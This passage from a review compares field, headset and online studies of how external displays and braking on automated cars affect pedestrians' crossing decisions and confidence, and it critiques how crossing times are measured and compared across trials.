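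Thirty-two people completed the trial, 18 men and 14 women with an average age of 39.7. They took part in pairs, one riding in the car while the other crossed, and then swapped. Each pedestrian first watched the car drive past without stopping, so that they would not assume it would stop, and then faced the four combinations of braking and display in random order. Half had already ridden in the car while it stopped for their partner. Riding first did not affect how they crossed, and their questionnaire answers differed from the other group's in only two of 24 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

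### Finding the moment of decision

Participants stood with their backs to the road until a researcher told them to turn round and walk. Parked cars and plants hid the traffic for the first two or three steps. Some people then stopped to look, some slowed down and others kept walking. They did not press a button or raise an arm to mark a decision.

Izquierdo and colleagues reasoned that a decision to cross can't be observed directly and shows in behaviour only after a delay that varies from person to person. They therefore recorded the first video frame in which the pedestrian entered the car's lane, which the road markings made easy to identify. The car's log gave its distance and speed at that moment. Dividing distance by speed gives the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept that speed. In one crossing, the car was 8 metres away and travelling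 at 17 km/h, so the time to collision was 1.7 seconds.

The moment a pedestrian enters the lane is easy to observe, but because they must first walk to the lane, someone who decides early and walks slowly can enter it at the same time as someone who decides late and hurries.

For *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, the team tried to find the decision itself, using four rules:

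- If the pedestrian had stopped, they decided in the first frame that showed them moving into the crossing.
- If they had only slowed down, they decided when they sped up again.
- If they never changed pace, they decided when they saw the car.
- If they never looked at the car, they decided when they first appeared on its front camera.

The last two rules are conventions, because someone who walks on without slowing may have decided before or after seeing the car. The paper measures crossing initiation time from seeing the car to deciding to cross, so it is zero for people who never slow down.

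### What the display changed

With gentle braking, people who saw the display on entered the lane when the car was significantly further away. With aggressive braking, the display made no significant difference to the distance. Izquierdo and colleagues plot the distances but don't list the averages.

They also conclude that pedestrians crossed earlier when the car braked gently than when it braked aggressively, but distance is a poor measure of crossing time. Four seconds after passing the 40-metre mark, a gently braking car still has about 14 metres to go, while an aggressively braking one has about 9. The distances would therefore differ even if everyone entered the lane at the same moment. Comparing crossings with and without the display avoids this problem as long as the braking is the same.

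After each crossing, participants described the car's braking and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that it would stop and yield. The averages here come from the published counts of answers.

| Answers from 32 people | Gentle, no display | Gentle, display | Aggressive, no display | Aggressive, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence that the car would stop | 5.25 | 6.16 | 4.69 | 5.31 |
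| Rated their confidence 6 or 7 | 15 | 26 | 10 | 17 |
| Called the braking conservative | 18 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Called the braking adequate | 14 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| Called the braking aggressive | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The display significantly raised confidence whether the car braked gently or aggressively. People were about as confident when the car braked aggressively with the display on as when it braked gently without the display. In the preprint, gentle braking also significantly raised confidence when there was no display, but this effect was no longer significant after the journal article corrected for multiple comparisons.

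The abstracts describe these answers as perceptions of safety, but the question was about whether the car would stop. People can be sure a car will stop and still feel uneasy walking in front of it, so the field study is only indirect evidence on perceived safety.

After the trial, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about dealing with an automated vehicle as a pedestrian than before, and one said they were less confident. The car had stopped for them every time they crossed.

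### Why aggressive braking cancelled the earlier crossing

Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that people gave more weight to the risk they saw in the car's movement than to the light, so the display raised confidence without changing behaviour when the situation was dangerous. This is plausible, but few participants seem to have found the situation dangerous. Without the display, 21 of the 32 called the aggressive braking adequate, and nobody rated it more than "somewhat aggressive". The braking was also no harder than the early, milder braking in the Braunschweig trial.

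The timing of the light is another possible explanation. The light turned green when the car began to brake, so it changed 20 metres later when the braking was aggressive. The car took 2.4 seconds to cover those 20 metres, and during that time pedestrians saw a red strip, which meant that the car was cruising. In Braunschweig the light began to pulse at the same distance with both kinds of braking, and people set off about a second sooner in both cases. To separate the effect of the light's timing from that of the braking, the Alcalá trial would have needed a condition in which the light turned green at 40 metres and the car began to brake at 20.

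One measurement also suggests that the display did have a small effect when the car braked aggressively. Time to collision was significantly shorter with the display than without it, though Izquierdo and colleagues do not discuss this result. Time to collision rises steeply just before a car stops, because its speed approaches zero while it is still a short distance from the pedestrian. People without the display may have waited for that moment, while some people with it may have gone slightly earlier. This would barely change the measured distance, since an aggressively braking car covers only 0.9 metres in its last second.

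### The same crossing in a headset

*Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023) describes the virtual half of the experiment, which used a copy of the crossing built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The copy had the same road width, signs, parked cars and plants, and the virtual car had the same speed, braking and display as the real one. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 wore a virtual reality headset and motion sensors and walked within a space of three metres by eight. Half had never used such a headset before.

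In virtual reality, the display made people enter the lane with the car significantly further away under both kinds of braking. The street trial did not find this effect when the car braked late, so the virtual results alone would have led to a different conclusion about late braking.

The team's 2024 paper on the behavioural gap compares the two settings directly. It reports each difference as a percentage of certainty that people were more cautious in the headset. This percentage is one minus the p-value of a one-sided test, and it does not measure the size of the difference. The table converts the percentages back to p-values. Small values mean that people were significantly more cautious in the headset, and values above .5 mean that the difference was in the opposite direction.

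| Sign of more caution in the headset | Gentle, no display | Gentle, display | Aggressive, no display | Aggressive, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car closer when they decided to cross | .002 | .12 | .007 | .22 |
| Longer crossing initiation time | .04 | .33 | .12 | .66 |
| Felt less safe | .006 | .44 | .08 | .72 |
| Looked at the car for longer while crossing | .001 | .003 | .001 | .001 |

Without the display, people in the headset let the car come closer before deciding to cross. They also felt less safe, although with aggressive braking that difference was not quite significant. With the display on, these differences were not significant, but people in the headset still looked at the car longer as they crossed, as they did in every condition. The team thinks people were curious about the virtual car, but people may also have watched it longer because they found its movement hard to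 judge.

These results show how virtual reality could exaggerate the benefit of a display, which is the difference between crossings with and without it. If a headset makes people hesitate only when there is no display, the difference grows even though they respond to the display much as they would on the street. This could help explain why, as some reviewers maintain, displays do better in virtual reality than with real cars.

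The evidence for this in Alcalá is indirect. Under aggressive braking, the team found a significant effect of the display in the headset but not on the street, and did not test whether the two effects differed. The lack of a significant gap between headset and street when the display was on also does not show that people behaved the same in both. With 18 people, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Under gentle braking with the display on, the gap in distance still pointed towards more caution in the headset.

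The way people walked suggests the opposite conclusion, that the display had a larger effect on the street than in the headset, even with aggressive braking. The team counted strides in a four-second window around the decision. On the street, the display raised the average from 2.5 to 3.3 strides with gentle braking and from 2.3 to 2.9 with aggressive braking. In the headset, it rose only from 2.2 to 2.5 and from 2.3 to 2.7. With the display on, the most common stepping rate rose from 0.73 to 0.98 steps per second on the street but stayed at 0.73 in the headset. The measurements are rough because the team estimated body positions from the car's camera on the street and from sensors in the headset, and its method could only distinguish rates about 0.24 steps per second apart.

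The team also used Fisher's method to combine distance, perceived safety, perceived aggressiveness of the braking and crossing initiation time into a single figure for each condition. Without the display, the team reports 99.9% certainty that participants were more cautious in the headset when the car braked gently, and 99.7% when it braked aggressively. With the display, the figures were 72.5% and 26.4% respectively. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but these came from the same people, and someone who takes longer to decide will also have the car closer. The two highest figures therefore overstate the certainty.

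### Where the accounts disagree

The papers differ on what participants were rating. According to Martín Serrano and colleagues, the researcher asked people in the headset how confident they were that the car would stop. The 2024 comparison gives the first question as how safe they felt at the scene. Both papers report the same pattern of significant differences for the headset, so they probably describe the same answers. The matching "felt safety" ratings from the street and the headset may therefore measure confidence that the car would stop.

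They also differ on when the light turned green. According to the field study, it changed as braking began. According to the comparison, it changed after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance, 1.6 seconds into gentle braking or 0.8 seconds into aggressive braking. If the comparison is right, the display never gave people earlier notice than the car's movement, because the car had already slowed to 25 km/h when the light changed. The display's benefit would then have come from making the slowing easier to recognise.

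The comparison does not report whether people met the real car or the virtual one first. If they met the real car first, then by the time they put on the headset they already knew that the car always stopped, which makes their caution there more striking. If they met the virtual car first, some of that caution may have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

### Other crossings tested both ways

Other researchers have made similar comparisons without a display, showing how a headset changes the behaviour that displays are meant to influence. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021), three groups of thirty people stood beside a single lane on a test track near Munich, in a CAVE simulator or in a headset version of the same place. Two cars passed at a steady 30 or 50 km/h, one to five seconds apart, and participants stepped forward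 if they would have crossed between them.

| Outcome | Test track | CAVE simulator | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Accepted gaps that would have been too short to cross safely | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Car's speed affected which gaps people accepted | No | Yes | Yes |

On the track, most people stepped forward before the first car had completely passed. In both simulators they started later, especially when the cars were faster, which agrees with the hesitation the Alcalá team found in the headset when the car had no display. People in the headset made up for starting late by refusing more gaps, but in the CAVE simulator they accepted nearly as many as on the track, and about one in nine of the gaps they accepted would have been unsafe.

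Schneider and colleagues used different participants in each setting, and the track was in Germany while both simulators were in France. Some of the difference between the track and the simulators could therefore come from the participants or their local traffic habits. That can't explain why the CAVE simulator and the headset differed, since both were in the same building in Versailles.

In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (2020), Feldstein and Dyszak had 30 participants face an approaching car in both settings and step back when they judged it no longer safe to cross, as in the 2018 Delft trial. Participants were less cautious in virtual reality, where they stepped back later, when the car was fewer seconds away. There they seemed to rely on the car's distance rather than on how soon it would arrive.

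The difference in task may explain the disagreement. People asked to step back leave a smaller margin if they misjudge the car's speed or react late. People asked to step forward and cross start later, or not at all, if they are slow or unsure. A headset that makes cars harder to judge could therefore make people look reckless when stepping back and cautious when crossing.

*Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, a comparison from Virginia Tech, found no significant difference between real and virtual settings in people's intention to cross, their estimates of distance or how safe they felt, although their estimates of speed did differ. It concludes that virtual reality is a suitable tool for vehicle speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The Alcalá car was slower than that, yet when it had no display, people behaved differently in the headset than in the real crossing. Low vehicle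 speed alone is therefore not enough to show that virtual results can be trusted.

### What one comparison can establish

The Alcalá comparison does support using virtual reality to test whether a display has an effect in a given direction. With gentle braking, the display led people to cross when the car was further away and raised their confidence, both on the street and in the headset. A simulator can correctly show which of two cars people prefer to walk in front of even if it misestimates how cautious they are.

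The experiment can't provide a factor for converting a gain in a headset into a gain on the street. The gap between the two depended on whether the display was on and how the car braked, and its direction depended on whether the team measured distance or strides. It also depended on the simulation. The virtual scene ran at only 15 to 20 frames per second, some participants did not hear the engine, and the team thinks the virtual light was more conspicuous than the real one. A simulation with a dimmer light and a higher frame rate might show a smaller gap, or one in the other direction.

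The Alcalá comparison also does not cover the results on misleading signals, which depend most on simulators. Both the real car and the virtual one always stopped for people who were crossing. If people rely more on displays in a headset than on the street, the Leeds experiments may overstate how many pedestrians a false signal would lead into the road. Even that is uncertain, because in the Alcalá walking data the display had more effect on the street than in the headset.

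The street half of the experiment was also staged, with one car, one pedestrian at a time, clear weather and a researcher saying when to walk. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 33 people encountered robotaxis at intersections without traffic signals in a commercial service area. Researchers could test the headset against unstaged traffic by building a virtual copy of one of those intersections.

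## How the displays, the braking and the participants differ between trials

Almost every team built its own display, chose its own braking and recruited its own participants. The table compares 19 trials in which a display signalled that a vehicle was yielding. They include a hidden-driver trial run over three sessions in Darmstadt (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022, *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*) and a French headset study of age (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*).

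| Trial | Display and its place | Message | Onset | Approach speed; where braking began | Right of way or crossing place | Meaning explained? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Clercq and colleagues, 2019 (headset) | Green-to-cyan brake lamps, light bar, smile or text; front | Yielding, or instruction | 1.1 s before braking, with it, or 1.3 s after | 50 km/h; 35 m | Unmarked street | No | 28, average age 24.6 |
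| Kooijman and colleagues, 2019 (headset) | Text or front brake lamps | Yielding, or instruction | With braking | –; about 30 m | Zebra crossing | No | 24 |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues, 2020 (CAVE) | White band; top edges and grille | Yielding | 1 s before or after braking | 48 km/h; 43 or 33 m | One-lane street | Yes | 60, aged 18–35 |
| Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022 (CAVE) | Cyan band or flashing headlights | Yielding | With braking | 40–56 km/h; 38.5 m | One-lane street | No | 40 |
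| Bellet and colleagues, 2022 (headset) | Symbols on grille; amber, then green crossing projected on road | Wait, then cross | With braking | –; braked over 28 or 8 m | Unmarked street | No | 20 younger, 20 older |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 (headset) | Cyan band round windscreen, or flashing headlights | Yielding | With braking | 48 km/h; 40 m | Street near a traffic light | No | 30 |
| Tran and colleagues, 2024 (headset) | Cyan band; green or red crossing projected on road | Yielding, then cross or wait | With braking; crossing after the stop | – | Two-way street | To some | 32 |
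| Sun and colleagues, 2025 (headset) | Text | Instruction | 1.4 s before braking, or only when needed | 25 km/h; 15 m | Two-way street | – | 32 |
| Almeida and colleagues, 2026 (headset) | Cyan band | Yielding or not yielding | 0.7–1 s before braking | 35–50 km/h; 25 m | – | Yes | 41 |
| Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026 (headset) | Cyan band | Yielding | With braking | 20 km/h; 20 m | Equal priority | Yes | 40 |
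| Ye and colleagues, 2026 (headset) | Text | Car's action, or instruction | – | 14.4 km/h; – | Two lanes | – | 45, aged 20–28 |
| Habibovic and colleagues, 2018 (hidden driver) | Light band on windscreen | Automated, yielding, about to leave | 7–8 s before braking (first experiment) | 12 km/h (first experiment); 10 m (garage) | Zebra crossing; garage | Yes, in the garage | 9; 24 |
| Faas and colleagues, 2020 (hidden driver) | Light band | Status, detection, intent | – | 30 km/h; 25 m | Intersection; parking lot | – | 59 |
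| Loew and colleagues, 2022 (hidden driver) | Cyan band round the car | Yielding or detection | With braking | 20 km/h; 7 m | Pedestrian | No | 30, average age 25 |
| Joisten and colleagues, 2022 (hidden driver) | Light band on roof | Status, or status, detection and yielding | With braking | 20 km/h; 22.2 m | Shared space | Yes | 21, aged 21–26 |
| Horn and colleagues, 2023 (self-driving) | Cyan band; bottom of windscreen | Yielding or detection | When the car responded to the pedestrian | Up to 13 km/h; set by the car | Test track | No | 24 company employees, aged 24–62 |
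| Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024 (self-driving) | Red, then green strip; bumper | Keeping speed; responding to something ahead | With braking | 30 km/h; 40 or 20 m | Zebra crossing | Yes | 32, average age 39.7 |
| Lau and colleagues, 2024 (hidden driver) | Cyan band under windscreen | Status, or status and yielding | With early braking; 0.9 s before late braking | 30 km/h; 27.5 or 20 m | Vehicle | Yes, with practice | 43, average age 34 |
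| Large and colleagues, 2025 (hidden driver) | Face, car picture or moving eye; bonnet or above windscreen | Yielding | With braking | – | Pedestrian at three places of four | No | 520 passers-by |

The cars approached at speeds from 12 to 56 km/h, but most trials were similar in how long before the car's arrival the display changed. Dividing the car's distance at that moment by its speed gives the time it would have needed to arrive without braking. This was between about 2.4 and 4.8 seconds in most of the trials for which both figures are known. It was 3.6 seconds for the earliest signal in the 2019 headset experiment, 3.3 for the Braunschweig van and 4 in Darmstadt. Most of these displays therefore came on when the car was close to three seconds away, and people usually stay on the kerb when it is any closer than that. The exceptions were the Munich campus trial, where the light came on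 when the car was 1.3 seconds away, and the first Gothenburg experiment, where the car was about 13 seconds away.

In six of the trials, the display changed before braking began in at least one condition. In most of the others, it changed as the car began to brake, so those trials tested whether a light makes braking easier to recognise, not whether knowing about a stop in advance helps.

Braking differed far more than speed. The cars in Darmstadt and on the Munich campus both approached at 20 km/h, with a light band that came on as braking began. The Darmstadt car slowed at an average of 0.55 m/s² and took more than seven seconds to stop, while the Munich car slowed at roughly 5 m/s² and stopped in just over a second. Pedestrians in Darmstadt therefore had several more seconds to use the display while the car was still moving.

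Researchers have rarely studied some of these differences directly. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues count 89 publications on what displays communicate and 88 on vehicle motion, but only 16 on colour, 15 on position, 13 on familiarity and 12 on timing. Yet in the 2019 headset experiment, timing made more difference than the choice of display.

### Colour, position and wording

The best evidence on display design comes from an online experiment by Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021), *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?*, because it changed the display while keeping the street and the car the same. They recruited people through a crowdsourcing website and kept the data of 1,434 of them, from 91 countries. Each participant watched about 40 of 276 ten-second videos and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The team adapted the virtual street from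 the 2019 headset experiment. The car again drove at 50 km/h and, if it yielded, began to brake 35 metres away.

The display was a light bar, an instruction (WALK or DON'T WALK) or a statement about the car (WILL STOP or WON'T STOP). It was red, green or cyan, was on the bumper, windscreen or roof, and came on when the car was 50 or 35 metres away. Some videos also had a moving billboard and a flickering banner in the background, which made no significant difference.

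When the car yielded, people felt safest with WALK, followed by WILL STOP and then the light bar. Green and cyan displays made them feel safer than red ones, whether or not the car yielded, with no difference between green and cyan. People seem to have read the colour as an instruction to themselves, as at a traffic light, though red could equally have meant that the car was braking.

This is a problem for the many designers who chose cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic. It may also explain part of the 2019 result for the front brake lights, which changed from green to cyan when the car yielded. If people take both colours to mean "go", the two states are hard to tell apart. But the online team used a greenish cyan and could not control how each participant's screen displayed it. In an earlier survey by Dey and colleagues that used pure cyan, people considered the colour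 neutral, though some thought it close enough to green to serve as a yielding signal.

Displays on the bumper did best when the car yielded, followed by the roof and then the windscreen. Bazilinskyy and colleagues think the slope of the windscreen made the display harder to see. The bands in Turin and in the 2024 Leeds experiment were on or around the windscreen and did not make people cross sooner. But the Braunschweig band was just below the windscreen, and people crossed about a second sooner with it, so position can't be the main reason the trials disagree.

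In the online experiment, the green or cyan WALK worked better when it came on at 35 metres than at 50, whereas in 2019 the earliest displays did best. The online team suggests that people could not read the text from 50 metres or did not notice it appear. A red light bar, which needed no reading, made people release the key sooner when it came on early. How early a display can usefully change therefore depends on how far away people can make it out.

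When the car did not yield, red text and a red light bar worked equally well, and both differed only slightly from no display. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports a recommendation to use displays only when crossing is safe, because people may misread a message that the car is not yielding. The flashing light in Portugal discouraged crossing, but participants knew what it meant.

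An online video is a weak substitute for a street, and at any given moment about 7.5% of participants were holding the key in front of a car that wasn't stopping, which suggests that some were not paying attention. The large sample partly makes up for this, and the results for the four best-represented countries agreed closely, with correlations between .93 and .98. A more serious limit is that the car was alone on the road. The main risk of a WALK instruction is that it misleads pedestrians about a second car, so the experiment measured the instruction's benefit without that risk. The two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues did show it.

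### Explanation and repeated exposure

Light bands mostly did better in trials that explained them. People who knew what the band meant set off 0.5 to 1.2 seconds sooner in Portugal and in the two Braunschweig experiments. In Leeds and Turin, where people got no explanation, they set off at most about 0.2 seconds sooner. The exceptions are the Munich campus trial, where people crossed sooner without an explanation, and the Ulm trial, where they did not cross significantly sooner with one.

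These trials differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of an explanation by comparing them. The BMW simulator study, which found a gain only after explaining its displays, is better evidence.

In the Leeds CAVE simulator, the gain from the unexplained band grew, which suggests that experience can partly replace an explanation. To study experience over a longer period, Joisten and colleagues invited the same people to three sessions within five days. They trained everyone at the start of each session, so only experience changed.

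In each session, participants first met an ordinary car with a visible driver, and then the same car with the driver hidden and a light band on the roof. The band showed one group only that the car was driving itself, while for the other group it also lit up on the side nearest the pedestrian and pulsed when the car yielded. The table gives the share of a yielding car's approach, from 40 to 2 metres away, over which participants held a button to show they felt safe to cross.

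| Session | Ordinary car | Automated car, status message only | Automated car, status, detection and yielding messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Second | 80% | 84% | 83% |
| Third | 84% | 87% | 84% |

In the first session, the share of the approach during which participants felt safe was ten percentage points higher with the automated car than with the ordinary one. The difference fell to three points in the second session and two in the third, and neither was significant. Part of the early difference may be an order effect, because the ordinary car always came first and participants were still new to the task in the first session.

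The two versions of the band did not differ significantly (p = .962). Joisten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fuller message strengthened the effect of experience, because by the third session the group with that message held the button in every trial once the car was within ten metres, while the other group still hesitated at about five metres. They may be right, since a yielding message should help when a slow car is close, but the conclusion is based on the shape of two curves from groups of ten and seven people.

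People did not become careless with experience. When the automated car kept its speed, they held the button for 47% to 49% of the approach in every session. The band never signalled yielding in those trials, so the results do not show how experienced users would respond to a false signal.

According to Joisten and colleagues, an earlier study by Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) also found that people became more confident over repeated sessions. Participants watched videos of automated cars in three sessions, and they decided faster and felt safer as the sessions went on.

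How useful a display appears therefore depends on when its effect is measured. An unexplained band has almost no benefit at first but gains some as people learn what it means. An explained band can help at once, but its advantage may shrink as people learn that the car stops anyway. Most of the trials in the table lasted a single session, so they measured early effects.

### Age

Participants in most of the trials were in their twenties or thirties on average. The French study had two groups of 20 people, one averaging 25 years old and the other 67.5. Participants in that study wore a headset and stood on a virtual pavement while a car yielded in eight ways, combining four kinds of braking with two stopping distances. They rated the safety of each manoeuvre from 0 to 100 without crossing, and also rated the same manoeuvres from inside the car in a driving simulator.

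Without a display, older pedestrians rated an emergency stop safer than younger ones did, at 67 against 51, when the car braked violently over eight metres and stopped five metres away. As passengers, older people rated the same stop 36 points lower than they had as pedestrians. Evidently they could tell how harsh the braking was from inside the car but had trouble seeing it from the pavement.

Older and younger participants gave more similar ratings with the display. As pedestrians, they still differed significantly only for the emergency stop two metres away, where the gap shrank from 15 points to 10. The display also raised older pedestrians' acceptance of automated cars from 56 to 93 out of 100. Younger pedestrians' acceptance rose from 72 to about the same level.

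Bellet and colleagues conclude that the display helped older people to judge the braking. Practice may account for some of the change, because everyone first rated the eight manoeuvres without the display. The display also gave no direct information about how hard the car was braking. It showed the invitation to cross only after the car had stopped, so it could reassure people but wasn't meant to make them cross sooner.

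The 2024 review of virtual reality studies also cites a finding that older adults consider displays more useful than younger adults do. If older people find it harder to judge a vehicle's motion, the trials with students may underestimate both how much displays help them and how dangerous a false signal is to them. Someone who cannot easily see whether a car is slowing is less likely to notice that the signal is wrong. Children, who waited for a late signal in the 2024 experiment, may differ from both groups.

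### Displays in service and the rules on them

The displays on the road look little like those in the experiments. When a Waymo car yields, its roof dome shows shifting grey and white rectangles to people in front and a yellow pedestrian symbol to drivers behind. According to Tran and colleagues' 2026 review, the dome began in 2020 as a way for riders to find their car, and by 2023 it also warned others about crossing pedestrians and passengers getting in or out.

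The tested designs closest to Waymo's dome are the Darmstadt roof band and the virtual dome that turned from red to green in the experiment with children. The online experiment suggests that the roof is a reasonable place for a display, but that an abstract pattern isn't much use to people until it is explained. Pedestrians who encounter Waymo's cars get no explanation unless they look it up. Waymo (2023) describes user studies of the alerts that tell riders about approaching cyclists before they open a door, but these tested passengers rather than pedestrians. There appear to be no published figures on whether the dome makes pedestrians cross sooner or feel safer.

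Other fleets rely mainly on motion. Tran and colleagues found no widely deployed displays on the cars of Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai in China, while the American company Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. For pedestrians who meet the Chinese cars, the relevant trial conditions are those without a display, and the way the car brakes matters most. The 2024 review reports that early braking can show that a car is giving way and makes pedestrians comfortable. It also reports that early braking shortens crossing initiation time in studies that measured it relative to the moment the vehicle stopped.

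Existing and proposed lighting rules would exclude some of the displays tested in the experiments. Singapore is the only country in Tran and colleagues' review with a law in force on external signals for automated vehicles, and it requires distinctive lighting to show that a vehicle is driving itself. UN Regulation 149 allows only white symbols in road projections, which would rule out the red, amber and green crossings tested in Sydney and France. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft of a UN regulation that the lighting experts' group circulated in September 2026, covers blue-green lamps that switch on automatically when a vehicle drives itself. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal of the same date, would prohibit these lamps from flashing or changing brightness, except to dim at night. The lamps could then show a vehicle's status, but they couldn't use the pulse that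 signalled yielding in most of the light-band trials. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninety-fourth session* (2026), for the UN lighting group's April 2026 meeting, also includes a principle of "prohibited if not allowed" for lamps. In the United States, the federal lighting standard restricts the colour, position and flashing of exterior lamps, and the road safety regulator NHTSA has announced plans to amend it for automated vehicles without manual controls.

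The online experiment adds to the concern that some pedestrians may read a steady blue-green lamp as green. They could then take a lamp that means "I am driving automatically" as permission to cross, even though it would stay lit on cars that are not going to stop. In Braunschweig, people set off no sooner with the steady cyan band than with no display, which is reassuring, but the researchers had told them what it meant. It would be better to test passers-by who have never heard of the lamps.

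## How crossing time and perceived safety were measured, and whether results can be pooled

Two trials with the same light band, the same braking and similar participants could still report different gains, because researchers time crossings and record feelings of safety in different ways. *Pedestrians' Interaction with eHMI-equipped Autonomous Vehicles* (Man, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 38 studies, lists crossing initiation time, response time, walking speed and eye-tracking data as the usual measures of crossing behaviour. Studies that use the same term often measure different things.

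### Where the clock starts and stops

Trials differ in which event starts the clock and which action stops it. Rouchitsas and Alm report that, in two early trials, Clamann's team started timing when a pedestrian looked at the van's display, while Othersen and colleagues (2018), working in virtual reality, started when the car had stopped completely. Later trials defined crossing time in still other ways.

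| Trial | The clock starts when | The clock stops when the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Clamann and colleagues, 2017 | the pedestrian looks at the display | starts to cross |
| Othersen and colleagues, 2018 | the vehicle has stopped | starts to cross |
| Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022 | the rear of the previous car has passed | starts to cross |
| *Go Ahead, Please!*, 2022 | the front wheel reaches a line 7 m away | bends a leg for the first step |
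| Horn and colleagues, 2023 | the vehicle begins to brake | raises an arm |
| Lau and colleagues, 2024 | the vehicle begins to brake | starts to cross |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | the participant first looks at the car | starts to cross |
| Almeida and colleagues, 2026 | the rear of the previous car has passed | presses a button |
| Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026 | the trial begins | starts to cross |

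With a light band, people set off after an average of 12.7 seconds in the Braunschweig headset experiment and 1.41 seconds on the Munich campus, but both averages fall within about a third of a second of the moment the vehicle stopped. The 11-second difference arises because timing began at the start of the trial in Braunschweig, but only when the car was 7 metres away in Munich.

The time a display saves is easier to compare across studies than the crossing times themselves. If a car approaches in the same way with and without a display, starting the clock two seconds earlier adds two seconds to both averages and leaves the difference unchanged.

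This no longer works when the starting event depends on the pedestrian. Suppose someone leaves the kerb six seconds after a car appears, whether or not it has a display. Without a display, they first look at the car after two seconds, so Sun and colleagues' method gives a crossing initiation time of four seconds. If a bright display catches their eye one second sooner, the time rises to five seconds, and the display seems to have slowed them down even though they left at the same moment.

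The comparison could also be biased if seeing a display changes how people react to a car without one. Rouchitsas and Alm describe an experiment by Petzoldt and colleagues (2018) in which people watched videos of a car with a green brake light at the front. Once they were used to the light, they took longer to notice the car braking without it. So when each participant sees cars with and without a display, part of the measured gain may come from slower reactions to the car without one.

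The action that stops the timer also matters. Kaß, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, criticise studies in which people only say what they would do, press a button or take one step forward, arguing that such simplified measures limit how far the results apply outside the experiment.

An average can also hide how many people changed their behaviour, because pedestrians often either leave before the car gets close or wait until it has almost stopped. Suppose five of ten pedestrians leave after half a second and the other five wait 4.5 seconds, so the average is 2.5 seconds. If a display persuades one of those who waited to leave early, the average falls by 0.4 seconds to 2.1, even though that person left four seconds sooner and the other nine did not change.

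### How long the vehicle takes to stop

A gain of one second can mean walking in front of a moving vehicle or waiting less in front of a stationary one. To tell which, one needs to know how long the vehicle took to stop. A vehicle that brakes evenly from speed *v* to a standstill has an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers its braking distance *d* in

t = 2d / v

In the 2019 headset experiment, the car braked from 50 km/h over 27.5 metres, which took 4.0 seconds. In the 2020 trial by Faas and colleagues, it braked from 30 km/h over 18 metres, which took 4.3 seconds. On the Munich campus, the car braked from 20 km/h over only 3 metres, which took 1.1 seconds.

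For three trials in which a light band signalled yielding, the table shows when people set off, on average, relative to the moment the vehicle stopped. These figures are the reported averages minus the stopping time.

| Trial | Time from braking to standstill | Average start without a display | Average start with the light band | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig test track, early yielding | 4.8 s | 1.7 s before the stop | 2.8 s before | 1.1 s |
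| Braunschweig test track, late yielding | 3.0 s | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before | 0.9 s |
| Braunschweig headset, both vehicles yielding | 5.6 s | 1.1 s after | 0.1 s before | 1.2 s |
| Munich campus | 1.1 s | 1.2 s after | 0.3 s after | 0.9 s |

The band saved about a second every time, but on the test track this led people to walk in front of a moving van. On the campus, the average pedestrian stepped off after the car had stopped, with or without a display. Some people stepped off sooner, since the times had a standard deviation of about one second.

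This reading of the campus trial depends on distances that may be wrong. Stopping from 20 km/h in 3 metres requires braking at about 5 m/s², roughly as hard as the aggressive braking that Dey and colleagues tested in 2021. But according to *Go Ahead, Please!*, the driver stopped the car with regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car. Regenerative braking is normally much gentler.

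If the car braked at 2 m/s² and did stop 3 metres after the line, it would have been travelling at only about 12 km/h when it reached the line, so it must have started slowing before the clock started. It would then have taken 1.7 seconds to stop. The average pedestrian with the light band would have set off just before the car stopped, and the average pedestrian without it about half a second after. Pedestrians would still have set off 0.89 seconds sooner with the display, but they would have seen the car slowing before the light came on.

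It is also uncertain exactly when the light came on, because a colleague hidden in the car switched it on by hand with a tablet, while the researchers started timing from the wheel's position on video. Any delay in pressing the tablet would have left participants less time to use the display than the paper's figures imply.

### Two gains of nearly a second

The 2019 headset experiment seems to agree closely with the Munich campus trial. The displays raised the feel-safe percentage by an average of 9.6 points over an 8.42-second period, or about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.89 seconds in the campus trial.

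However, the 0.8 seconds is extra time spent holding a button, and it does not have to come from pressing the button earlier. Someone might press it while the car is far away, let go as the car approaches, and press again once it has nearly stopped. If a display keeps them from letting go, the total rises even though they first felt safe at the same moment. On the campus, participants set off once per encounter, and nobody recorded whether they would have felt safe a few seconds earlier.

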